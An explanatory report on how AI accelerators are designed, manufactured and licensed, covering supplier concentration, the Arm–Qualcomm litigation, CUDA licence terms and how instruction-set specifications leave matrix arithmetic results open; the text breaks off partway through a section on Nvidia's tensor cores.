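# AI chip supply chains, shared instruction-set specifications and export controls

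## How an AI chip is made and which firms do what

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The two best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator, which does nearly all the arithmetic needed to train or run a large AI model.

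No company makes an AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia sells the most AI chips but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia, sells no chips under its own name. Other firms supply the design software, the memory and the final assembly. Governments that want to restrict a rival's access to AI chips look for the steps that only a few firms can carry out. Anyone who hopes that rival states could check each other's AI computations on chips that each side built for itself also needs to know which parts of a chip the two sides can build separately and which parts they would have to agree on.

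### From a specification to a file of shapes

Design starts from an instruction set architecture (ISA), the specification of the instructions a chip accepts and the result each must give. An instruction might add two numbers or, on an accelerator, multiply two small matrices. The ISA is a manual, often very long, used by both chip designers and the programmers who write compilers, the software that turns a program into the chip's instructions. Intel and AMD both build processors to the x86 instruction set, which is why the same copy of Windows runs on either firm's chips.

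The microarchitecture is the internal organisation by which a chip carries out its instruction set. It includes how many arithmetic units the chip has, how they share memory and how work moves between them. Nvidia says its current data-centre accelerator, the Rubin GPU, has 224 "streaming multiprocessors" (blocks of computing units that work largely independently) and 896 Tensor Cores (circuits for matrix multiplication). Two chips can differ in all of this and still run the same programs, though at different speeds. Architects pass the microarchitecture on as internal documents and software simulations, and outsiders usually see only a summary.

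Logic designers next write the circuit as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This text, called the register-transfer level (RTL) description, specifies which values the chip holds at each tick of its clock and the logic that produces the next ones. Design firms rarely write all of it themselves. They license ready-made blocks of chip design, called IP cores, for parts such as a small control processor or the circuits that connect the chip to its memory. The seller delivers an IP core either as RTL, which the buyer can adapt to different manufacturing processes, or as a finished layout that fits only one process.

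A chip like Rubin has 336 billion transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so engineers design it and check it before manufacture with electronic design automation (EDA) software. EDA programs first translate the description text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. They then place the gates on the silicon, route the wires, and simulate the result to test whether it is fast enough and works as described. Placing and routing, together called layout, require a process design kit, a set of rules and ready-made cells that the factory provides in confidence for one of its manufacturing processes. A design can therefore go to more than one factory until layout, but after that, switching factories means doing the layout again.

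At "tape-out", the design firm sends the factory the finished layout, a file with the exact geometric patterns of every transistor and wire. The factory uses it to make photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the patterns onto silicon. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports that a set of masks for an advanced process often costs tens of millions of dollars. Fixing a mistake found after tape-out almost always requires new masks, which cost a similar amount and add months of delay.

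### From silicon to a data centre

A foundry is a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Over months, it prints the patterns layer by layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, which are called dies once they are cut apart. Process names such as "3 nanometre" and "5 nanometre" no longer give the size of any particular feature, but a smaller number still means a newer process with more transistors in the same area. The printing equipment also limits how large a single die can be. Nvidia's Rubin joins two dies of the maximum size in one package so that they work as a single GPU.

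Memory is made in different factories from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside an AI accelerator in the same package. Its makers stack thin memory dies, run vertical connections through them, mount them on a base die that handles communication with the processor, and sell the finished stack. Accelerators need HBM because memory further away on the circuit board cannot deliver a neural network's parameters fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of the newest generation, HBM4, and can read 22 terabytes a second from it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

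Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks into one component. The usual method for leading AI chips is TSMC's "chip-on-wafer-on-substrate" (CoWoS). The research institute Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that TSMC places the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, do simpler packaging and much of the testing.

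The packaged accelerator then goes to contract manufacturers, who mount it on a board with power supplies and network links and fit the boards into servers and racks. Customers buy larger units than they used to. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company's data-centre products as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", and Nvidia now combines racks into groups of up to forty. The customer gets working hardware and software manuals. The firms upstream keep the circuit description, the netlist and the mask file, so whoever runs an AI chip usually cannot compare the silicon with the design.

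The logic die, the processor that most people mean by "chip", accounts for a small share of an AI chip's component cost. Epoch AI estimated that in the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63% of the component cost of leading AI chips, packaging 15%, logic dies 13%, and boards and other parts the rest. The estimates have wide margins (54 to 73% for memory if every input varies to its extreme), but memory is the largest cost throughout that range.

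### Why firms divide the work, and where they are joining it again

Cost is the main reason for the split between chip design and manufacture. A factory for the newest processes costs about $20 billion and loses value quickly, so its owner has to keep it full. Few chip designers could do that alone. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025; phones, personal computers and network equipment accounted for much of the rest. A foundry spreads the cost of the factory over all of these customers. Nvidia explains in the *Business* chapter of the same annual filing that contracting out manufacture lets it avoid many of the costs and risks of owning factories and concentrate on design.

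Design is also expensive, but most of the cost is skilled labour. Nvidia reports that it has spent more than $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding, and that about 31,000 of its 42,000 employees work in R&D. More than half of its engineers write software. Designing chips takes very different skills from making memory or running a foundry, where engineers spend years raising the share of usable dies on each wafer. EDA is another specialism, with the same economics as foundries, because hundreds of design firms need nearly the same tools and it would make no sense for each to write its own.

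Some of these divisions are now weakening. Many large cloud companies that used to only buy accelerators now design them too. Nvidia lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the competitors that do so. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators can spread the design cost across them, fit the chip to its own software, and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards its customers' business. It designed the Rubin platform's GPUs, CPUs, networking, power delivery and cooling together, treating the whole data centre as a single system.

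Manufacturing is consolidating as well. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, uses "Foundry 2.0" to describe the trend of one company taking on wafer production, advanced packaging and testing, with TSMC as the clearest case. Companies also fund firms in other layers of the supply chain. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys, an EDA company, in December 2025, according to ABI Research, and Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker. The US cloud companies have moved into chip design, but none has built a leading-edge chip factory.

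### Three chips traced

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is made under the standard arrangement. Nvidia owns the instruction set and designs the chip, and TSMC fabricates the dies on a 3-nanometre process. An early Notebookcheck report on the design listed the packaging as CoWoS-L, a variant of TSMC's method for very large packages. In February 2026 TrendForce (2026), a research firm in Taipei, expected Nvidia to buy HBM4 memory from all three manufacturers, since none of them could meet Rubin's needs alone. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products.

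At least two companies are involved in designing Google's TPU. Google defines the instruction set and the architecture. For most TPU generations, it has relied on Broadcom, a US chip company, to turn its circuit description into a physical layout, contribute IP cores such as the high-speed links between chips, and manage production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that Google holds no stock of finished TPUs because its "backend partners" hold it. TSMC fabricates and packages the chips. The memory comes from the same three makers that supply Nvidia. In August 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* ranked Google as the buyer whose demand for high-bandwidth memory was growing fastest.

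Huawei's Ascend series followed the same pattern until the US imposed restrictions. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, designed the chips, and MacroPolo's *Making the AI Chip*, a map of the industry from around 2019, lists TSMC as the manufacturer of Huawei's AI chip at the time. Today's supply chain is harder to describe because Huawei publishes little about it. Outside observers generally believe that SMIC, China's largest foundry, now makes the processor dies. For memory, Chinese firms relied for a while on stock bought abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US controls cut off these sales. In September 2025 Huawei announced that the next generation, the Ascend 950, would use HBM of its own design, but it did not name the factory that makes the memory.

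| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU v7 | Huawei Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the instruction set | Nvidia | Google | Huawei |
| Designer | Nvidia | Google, with Broadcom | Huawei (HiSilicon) |
| Fabrication of the processor dies | TSMC | TSMC | Undisclosed; probably SMIC |
| Memory | HBM4 from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | HBM3E from the same group of makers; split not public | HBM of Huawei's own design; manufacturer undisclosed |
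| Packaging | TSMC (CoWoS) | TSMC (CoWoS) | Undisclosed |

Each of the three chips has its own instruction set, owned by the firm that designs the chip. The AI accelerator market has no equivalent of x86, a single specification to which competitors build separately. The table also shows that separately designed chips can share manufacturers. Different teams design the Rubin GPU and the TPU, but both chips use the same foundry, the same packaging process and the same few memory makers. Buying one chip from Nvidia and one from Google therefore leaves a buyer with shared suppliers, where a single fault or hidden change could affect both chips. An Ascend with a Chinese processor die and Chinese memory comes much closer to having no supplier in common with either, though Chinese factories still use a good deal of foreign equipment.

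### How few suppliers, and how long a replacement would take

Market shares are available for most layers, but not all of them measure what matters for AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the most quoted foundry figures. These count revenue from every process, including old ones that make simple power and display chips, so they understate TSMC's position at the leading edge. For memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) separates HBM from the general market for working memory (DRAM). The EDA shares are for 2024, and two TrendForce articles differ by a percentage point on the two leading firms. For leading-edge fabrication and CoWoS, Epoch AI describes TSMC's position without giving a percentage.

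| Layer | Period | Main suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 2024 | Synopsys 31–32%, Cadence 29–30%, Siemens EDA 13% | TrendForce |
| Foundry work, all processes | Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | TrendForce |
| Fabrication at 3 and 5 nanometres | 2024–25 | TSMC, the "vast majority" | Epoch AI |
| HBM | Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Counterpoint Research |
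| CoWoS packaging | 2024–25 | TSMC, essentially all | Epoch AI |

TSMC's lead is still growing. Its share of all foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency. TSMC (2026) reports that 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from 7-nanometre and newer processes. Applied to TrendForce's total of $40.2 billion for the company, that percentage implies that TSMC earned several times as much from these processes alone as the $3.26 billion that Samsung, in second place, earned from all its foundry work.

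A layer is concentrated if a few suppliers hold a high share of its market. Its substitutability depends on how long a customer who lost its supplier would need to replace it. HBM is highly concentrated, with three firms making all of it, yet buyers shift between them within months. Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter of 2026, while SK hynix's fell from 58% to 50%. The speed of these shifts is limited by qualification, in which a chip designer tests whether a maker's stacks work in its package. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung was the first to qualify for HBM4 and began shipping in the second quarter. Interface timing problems delayed SK hynix's mass production to the third quarter, and TrendForce significantly cut its forecast for the company's HBM4 shipments.

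Replacing one of the three HBM makers with a newcomer is much harder. CXMT, a Chinese company, raised its share of the overall DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint's HBM table still lists only the three. The existing makers also cannot quickly cover for one another when all of them are sold out. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to continue through 2027.

TSMC has competitors at the leading edge of fabrication. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products made on their own 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026. A designer who moved to either would keep the instruction set, the microarchitecture and most of the circuit description, but would have to redo the layout with a new process design kit and then go through new masks, trial wafers and tests. If correcting one error at the same foundry takes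 months, moving to another foundry probably takes more than a year, even when capacity is available. Capacity was scarce in 2026. TrendForce reported that TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were fully booked, and TechInsights reported a general shortage at the leading edge. A new factory takes several years to build and bring to volume production.

Packaging has been quicker to expand. CoWoS was the worst bottleneck in the supply chain from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. The shortage eased as TSMC added capacity during 2025, although the same four companies still use 80 to 85% of the supply. Processor wafers were less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025, despite coming overwhelmingly from one firm, because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity. They couldn't do this for HBM and CoWoS, because almost nobody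 outside AI was using them.

EDA tools are slow to replace. In an interview published by SEMI, the industry's trade association, the speaker called an existing EDA tool difficult to dislodge. TSMC certifies design workflows for its newest processes together with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, so a newcomer needs the foundry's cooperation as well as good software. China has had strong reasons to develop its own tools for years, but TrendForce's *China’s EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) puts the country's self-sufficiency only a little above 10%. Supply can stop and restart almost at once, however, because the product is software. When the US government lifted a short-lived licence requirement in July 2025, Synopsys expected to restore full service to its Chinese customers within three working days.

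## Who owns instruction sets and chip designs, and how they are licensed

Nvidia, Google and Huawei do not offer other chip designers a general licence to their accelerators' instruction sets, but CPU makers have shared instruction sets for decades. Arm, a British company, built its business on licensing its instruction set and processor designs to other firms. Anyone may build a processor to RISC-V, a specification that a non-profit association publishes free of royalties. If rival parties wanted to share a chip specification, its licence terms would determine who could build to it, who could change it, and who controlled the tests that show whether a chip follows it.

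Owning an instruction-set manual is less straightforward than owning a chip design. In practice the owner relies on several rights: patents on features that any chip following the manual would need, copyright in the manual, the trademark, and control of confidential test programs. A licence is a contract in which the owner agrees not to use these rights against a particular designer, usually for a fee and a royalty on each chip sold.

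### Four different permissions

"Licensing an architecture" can mean permission to do any of four things, and firms often hold one without the others.

The broadest license permits a firm to implement the instruction set. Arm grants this through its Architecture License Agreement, under which the licensee gets the manual and designs its own microarchitecture. A cheaper and much more common license lets a firm use a finished core, such as Arm's Cortex-A720, and build the rest of its chip around it. Comparing two chips as a check on each other will not reveal design errors in a core that both use. The check is stronger when two firms have each designed their own core, because their designs have only the manual in common.

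Permission to extend the instruction set lets a designer add new instructions. Owners are often reluctant to grant it, because a program that uses one firm's additions will not run on another firm's chips. Permission to use the software tools covers the compilers and libraries that programmers need. Few CPU buyers think about this permission, because free compilers exist for the main CPU instruction sets. It is the only one of the four permissions that most outsiders get for Nvidia's GPUs.

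| | Implement the instruction set | Use a ready-made core | Add instructions | Use software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | Intel, AMD and very few others | Rarely on offer | Intel and AMD | Free compilers available |
| Arm | With an architecture licence | With a core licence | Mostly Arm; customers on a few small cores | Free compilers available |
| RISC-V | Anyone | From many vendors, some free | Anyone | Free compilers available |
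| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia only | No general offer | Nvidia only | CUDA licence, for Nvidia GPUs only |

### x86, Arm and RISC-V

Intel introduced x86 in 1978. AMD became a second manufacturer because IBM did not want its personal computer to depend on a single supplier. AMD later wrote the 64-bit extension that all current x86 processors use, and Intel adopted it. Since then each company has needed the other's patents. Their 2009 cross-licence ends if another company takes over either of them, which makes both firms difficult to buy. VIA Technologies of Taiwan holds older x86 rights, and Zhaoxin, its joint venture with the Shanghai government, sells x86 processors in China. No company offers x86 licences to new entrants.

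Arm will sell a licence to almost any firm that can pay. Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia design their own Arm-compatible cores, while most other customers use Arm's. Arm also offers "compute subsystems", larger blocks in which it has already connected the cores to the surrounding circuits. Microsoft builds its Cobalt data-centre CPUs from one. Customers who license more of Arm's design work generally pay more per chip, which gives Arm a reason to prefer them to customers who license only the instruction set.

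RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. RISC-V International, an association based in Switzerland, now maintains it and publishes the specification under a Creative Commons licence. Designers can use the specification without signing a contract or paying a royalty. But the licence covers only the specification, so a company that builds a RISC-V core can keep the core's design secret and charge for it, as SiFive does. Others, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences with its XiangShan cores, publish the whole circuit description. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "open" whether anyone outside the manufacturer can inspect a particular chip. An open specification also does not protect against third-party patents on a particular circuit, or against export controls, which can apply to RISC-V designs as well as Arm's.

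RISC-V reserves part of its encoding space for designers' own instructions. This appeals to AI chip firms, which can add matrix instructions without asking permission, but it weakens the common standard because two accelerators with different private matrix instructions share only the part of the specification that does the least AI arithmetic. RISC-V International can ratify a standard extension and control who uses the RISC-V name, but it cannot make designers use that extension.

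### Nvidia's virtual instruction set and the CUDA licence

Programs for Nvidia GPUs pass through two instruction sets. Programmers usually write in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the compiler translates the program into PTX (parallel thread execution). Nvidia documents PTX in a public manual and keeps it largely stable between GPU generations. Nvidia's software then translates PTX into the machine code of the particular GPU, often called SASS. SASS changes between generations, and Nvidia publishes little more than lists of its instruction names. AMD publishes manuals for the machine instructions of its data-centre GPUs but does not invite others to build chips that use those instructions.

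PTX is the closest thing to a public specification for the most widely used AI chips, but Nvidia alone controls how PTX is translated into the instructions the hardware runs. PTX also does not fully specify some of the arithmetic.

Other firms could in principle write their own translator from PTX to their own chips. ZLUDA, an independent project that runs CUDA programs on other companies' GPUs, does something close to this. But under NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2025), users may develop applications with the CUDA toolkit only for systems with Nvidia GPUs, and may not "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" the toolkit's output to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, the translation clause was missing from the licence text installed with CUDA 11.4 and 11.5 and appeared with version 11.6.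 The article suggested that ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers were the likely targets.

The translation ban in Nvidia's toolkit licence covers only compiled output. A programmer who still has the original source code can convert it and compile it with another company's tools, and AMD supplies a converter for this purpose. The ban is also a contract term, so it binds only people who accept the licence. If a chip designer worked only from the public PTX manual and never installed the toolkit, Nvidia's ability to stop them would depend on patents and copyright. The licence would not help such a designer, though, because it contains no permission to build hardware and Nvidia reserves every right it does not expressly grant.

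### Arm v. Qualcomm

Arm and Qualcomm, a US maker of phone and laptop chips, have been in court since 2022 over what an architecture licence covers. The dispute began with Nuvia, a start-up led by former Apple engineers who wanted to design server CPUs. Nuvia signed an architecture licence with Arm in September 2019. Qualcomm, which had held its own architecture licence since 2013, bought Nuvia in March 2021.

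Maryellen Noreika, the federal judge in Delaware who has heard both cases between Arm and Qualcomm, sets out the licence terms that led to the dispute in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Nuvia could not transfer its licence to a buyer without Arm's consent, and after a material breach each side had to return or destroy certain technology received from the other. Arm offered to consent if Qualcomm accepted Nuvia's contract terms, including the royalty rates. Qualcomm refused, saying its own licence was enough. Arm terminated Nuvia's licence from 1 March 2022 and sued Nuvia and Qualcomm that August.

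A lot of money depended on which licence applied. Arm's chief executive complained in an internal message that the Nuvia contract had left a way to "blow a hole" in Arm's revenue plan, since Qualcomm already had a licence for version 9 of the architecture.

In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered its new processors, including those containing designs acquired with Nuvia. The jurors could not agree whether Nuvia itself had breached its contract.

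Arm asked Judge Noreika to overturn the findings for Qualcomm. It argued that Qualcomm's licence required the technology to be developed by or for Qualcomm, whereas Nuvia's engineers had developed it before Qualcomm bought the company. Qualcomm replied that Nuvia had no finished product at the time of the purchase, that Qualcomm had cancelled the server CPU, and that design of the four disputed cores began between July 2021 and February 2023. Arm also argued that Qualcomm's licence covered only technology delivered under that licence, which excluded material delivered to Nuvia even if the material belonged to the same architecture. Noreika found that Arm had not put this argument to the jury, and that the jury could have rejected it anyway. She let the verdict stand in September 2025.

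The decision is a weaker guide to other architecture licences than the result suggests. Both companies had accepted that the disputed wording could reasonably be read in more than one way, so the jury had to decide what they had intended when they signed. Jurors saw messages in which senior Arm employees referred to Qualcomm's "reasonably bombproof arch license". A licensee with a different contract and less favourable messages from Arm might lose. Qualcomm would also have had a harder case if Nuvia had brought it a finished processor.

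Noreika ruled for Nuvia on the question that divided the jury, because Arm had not proved any harm. Arm had refused to disclose its contracts with other customers, which might have shown damage to its licensing business, and its chief executive had testified to record revenues after the termination. Arm had also failed to raise lost royalties in time. Qualcomm (2025) announced a "complete victory" and said the ruling confirmed that neither it nor Nuvia had breached the agreements. This overstates the ruling on Nuvia, since Noreika expressly declined to consider whether Nuvia had breached them. Sbeglia Nin (2025), in *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case*, reported that Arm would appeal, and Asianet Newsable's *Qualcomm, Arm Reportedly Head Back To Court With Billions In Potential Royalties* listed the appeal as still pending in October 2026.

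While the first case was still running, Arm threatened to terminate Qualcomm's own architecture licence, and the press reported the threat in October 2024. Arm withdrew it the following January, according to Thurrott's *Qualcomm Declares “Complete Litigation Victory” Over Arm*, but Qualcomm had by then begun preparing its own case. That case went to trial in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* is the main source for the outcome.

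Qualcomm alleged that Arm had withheld software patches and parts of the Arm Compliance Kit, which licensees use to test whether a custom processor behaves as Arm's manual requires. It also alleged that Arm had refused to renew its licences for three ready-made cores, and that the leaked threat had damaged its negotiations with Meta. The jury found that Arm had breached the architecture licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's dealings with Meta, but awarded only one dollar for each. Arm won on the other four claims, including those about ready-made cores. Tom's Hardware could not confirm which part of the architecture licence Arm had breached, but Engadget's *Qualcomm wins lawsuit against Arm but will only receive two bucks*, citing Reuters, reports that the breach was the withholding of patches and tools.

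The two dollars may be the least important part of the result. After the verdict, Noreika still had to decide whether the breach allowed Qualcomm to stop paying royalties for five years, a contractual remedy that Arm calls unenforceable. She also had to decide whether Arm had negotiated in good faith over future versions of the architecture. Qualcomm accounted for 9% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026.

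The compliance kit is probably the most useful detail in either case for anyone hoping to use a common specification. Qualcomm had the manual, a valid licence and some of the industry's best processor designers, but it still depended on Arm for the kit to check its work. RISC-V International publishes its architecture tests, so RISC-V designers don't depend on a licensor for them, although passing the tests is far from proof that a chip is correct.

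### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Arm now competes with its customers. In March 2026 it announced its first production chip, a data-centre CPU with up to 136 cores that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process (Arm, 2026). Meta is the lead customer and co-developer, and other buyers include OpenAI and Cerebras. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own Arm-based server CPUs, and Amazon said in a statement for the launch that its Arm-based CPUs made up most of the computing capacity it added in 2025. These companies now depend on a competitor for licences and technical support. Business Standard's *Explained* notes that this does not by itself breach any agreement. However, Arm now has a motive to favour its own chips, which it did not have when it only collected royalties. Qualcomm argued that Arm had undermined Qualcomm's talks with Meta partly to become a Meta supplier.

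In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own CPUs or accelerators to Nvidia's systems through NVLink, its high-speed link between chips. Qualcomm and Fujitsu were among the first to announce plans for compatible CPUs. Partners may use the link, but they get no right to implement PTX or Nvidia's machine code. Accelerators connected this way still run their own instruction sets, so the programme makes it easier to mix hardware but not to compare the chips' computations.

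Larger companies have also been buying RISC-V design firms. GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, agreed to buy MIPS in July 2025, and Qualcomm announced its purchase of Ventana Micro Systems that December. The buyers get engineers and proprietary cores but no control over RISC-V itself. They also avoid the problem that Qualcomm had with Nuvia, because the RISC-V instruction set requires no licence contract and they don't need anyone's consent to keep using it. Qualcomm's long dispute with Arm may have contributed to its decision to buy Ventana.

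The largest deal, between Nvidia and the US start-up Groq, was a rare case of a firm licensing out its accelerator technology. Groq designs the language processing unit (LPU), a chip for running trained models that uses on-chip memory instead of HBM. In December 2025, The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia, joining Big Tech deal spree, to license Groq technology, hire executives* reported that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hire its founder, its president and other engineers. Nvidia bought no shares in Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* breaks the price down into a $17 billion licence fee and $3 billion in Nvidia stock for engineers who moved.

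In accounting for the licence fee, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and future development. The split is rough because goodwill is whatever remains of the price after accountants value the identifiable assets. But it suggests that the right to use an accelerator design is worth far less without the people who can produce the next one.

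Groq formally retains the right to license the LPU to other companies, but it has given up chip design and now plans to run Nvidia racks built on the technology it licensed to Nvidia. Two former Groq engineers sued its former directors in October 2026, alleging that the deal was in substance a sale and deprived other shareholders of a proper vote and price. Groq calls the suit meritless. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq's "It's Really Not a Merger" Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* calls the licence "nominally nonexclusive".

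### What a licensor can take back

A company that has finished a chip design has the circuit description and layout on its own computers, and its customers often already have the chips. The licensor cannot delete these, but it can end the contract, sue, and stop supplying whatever the designer will need next. The harm to the designer depends on which type of license it held.

A firm that licensed a ready-made core is the most exposed. The licensor's circuit design is built into its chip, and removing it means designing a replacement and repeating the layout, masks and tests. Even if the licensor does not interfere with the current chip, it may decline to license the next core on terms the firm can accept.

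A firm that designed its own core under an architecture licence is in a less certain position. Arm wanted the court to enforce Nuvia's duty to return or destroy technology, which raised the question of how much of a licensee's own work that duty covers. The manual is clearly Arm's, but a circuit that the licensee's engineers designed to follow it is mostly their own work, though it may be unsellable without a licence. The jury deadlocked on this claim and the judge disposed of it on other grounds, so the case did not settle the question. Patches, compliance tests and access to new versions of the architecture gave Arm more practical influence than the threat of destruction did.

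Nobody can withdraw permission to use a published version of the RISC-V specification, because its Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. A designer can still lose access to a vendor's proprietary core or the right to use the RISC-V name.

Nvidia's customers own chips rather than designs, but they can lose the right to use Nvidia's software. Nvidia may terminate the CUDA licence if a user fails to fix a breach of its terms within 30 days, if the user sues Nvidia over the toolkit, or if Nvidia decides to stop providing the toolkit in a country. The user must then stop using the software and destroy all copies, although applications already distributed are unaffected. The agreement also covers Nvidia's display driver, so on a literal reading, a data centre that lost this licence would own working GPUs that it had no right to operate.

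All of these powers depend on a court that can enforce its orders against the designer, its foundry or its customers. Qualcomm uses outside foundries and sells worldwide, so an American court order could have stopped much of its business. A designer with a domestic foundry, a domestic market and a government unwilling to enforce foreign judgments could keep making its current chip, but it would not get the owner's later patches, tests or versions.

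## What an instruction-level specification fixes and what it leaves open

A designer with permission to build to an instruction set must still make the chip do what the specification requires, but the specification usually requires less than people expect. Two chips can both follow it correctly and still return different numbers for the same matrix multiplication, depending on how much of the arithmetic it defines.

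### A contract over visible state

An instruction-level specification defines, for each instruction, the next visible state given the current one. Visible state is everything a program can read, namely registers, memory and status flags. If register 1 holds 5 and register 2 holds 7, an instruction that adds them into register 3 must leave 12 there, move on to the next instruction and change nothing else. The specification leaves open how the chip reaches that state, which depends on its microarchitecture.

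In *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) put this in mathematical form and extended it to accelerators, many of which have no instruction set in the ordinary sense. They treat each command that the CPU sends to the accelerator as an instruction. Each instruction has a decode function, which determines whether it runs, and a next-state function N: (S × W) → S, which computes the new value of every state variable from the old state S and the inputs W. One example is an encryption accelerator with eight commands. Six read or write settings such as the address of the data, one polls for completion, and one starts the encryption. The next-state function of that last command replaces a stretch of memory with its encrypted form, and the model need not describe the circuit that does this. The team used standard verification tools to compare models like this with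 finished circuit descriptions, and found a bug in Rocket, a RISC-V processor core.

Specification writers leave some things open on purpose, because everything they fix limits chip designers' freedom. Most instruction sets don't specify timing or power. Other omissions change a program's numerical results, as with integer division by zero. RISC-V defines the result (every bit set to one) and x86 requires the processor to raise an error, but many programming languages leave it undefined. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on several accelerators, Nvidia's returned 4,294,967,295, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned the dividend plus one.

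Approximate functions are another gap. IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, requires basic operations to return the correctly rounded result, but it does not require this of functions such as the exponential. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia's circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots miss the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary place. Each input always gives the same output, so he could store the exponential circuit's output for every 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. A specification can still define an approximate instruction exactly. RISC-V's vector extension includes a reciprocal estimate accurate to only seven bits, but a published lookup table determines every bit of the answer.

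When a specification deliberately leaves behaviour open, Huang and colleagues require the modeller to include an explicit "choice variable", so anyone who reads the model can at least see the omission. AI chip makers have mostly not written down either the rule for their chips' matrix arithmetic or the choice it leaves open.

### Why the order of addition changes the answer

A floating-point number has a sign, a significand (its significant digits) and an exponent that places the binary point. In the 16-bit format fp16, the significand has 11 binary digits, so the format can represent every whole number up to 2048 but only the even ones between 2048 and 4096.

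A chip that adds 2048, 1 and 1 from left to right in fp16 returns 2048. The first sum, 2049, lies exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, the nearest values fp16 can hold. IEEE 754 by default rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, here 2048. Adding the second 1 produces the same tie and the same result. A second chip that adds the two ones first gets 2, then adds 2048 to get 2050, which fp16 holds exactly.

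Both chips have rounded every addition correctly. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). A specification that defines only addition therefore does not determine whether the sum is 2048 or 2050. To determine the sum, it would also have to fix the reduction order, the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

When a program consists of separate add instructions, it fixes the order of the additions, and two chips that follow IEEE 754 will produce the same result to the last bit. A matrix instruction performs many additions internally, so the programmer can't choose their order. Most of the arithmetic in AI models uses matrix instructions.

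### How a matrix unit adds

*Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) describes the operation as D ← D + AB, where A and B are small blocks of larger matrices, and notes that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google all provide it, with different block shapes and number formats. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that no specification defines the operation's standard output. The chipmakers also do not publish the exact arithmetic.

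Outsiders have had to work out the unspecified details by experiment. To find the reduction order, the order in which a unit adds its inputs, Xie and colleagues feed it one huge number, its negative, and many tiny equal numbers. Any tiny number added before the two huge ones cancel is lost to rounding, so the count of tiny numbers left in the result indicates the order. They needed nine algorithms to reproduce the results of ten GPU architectures, eight from Nvidia and two from AMD. They checked each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs.

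*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives the most detailed account of Nvidia's A100. The A100's matrix unit takes 16-bit inputs and keeps a running total, the accumulator, in fp32, a 32-bit format with a 24-bit significand.

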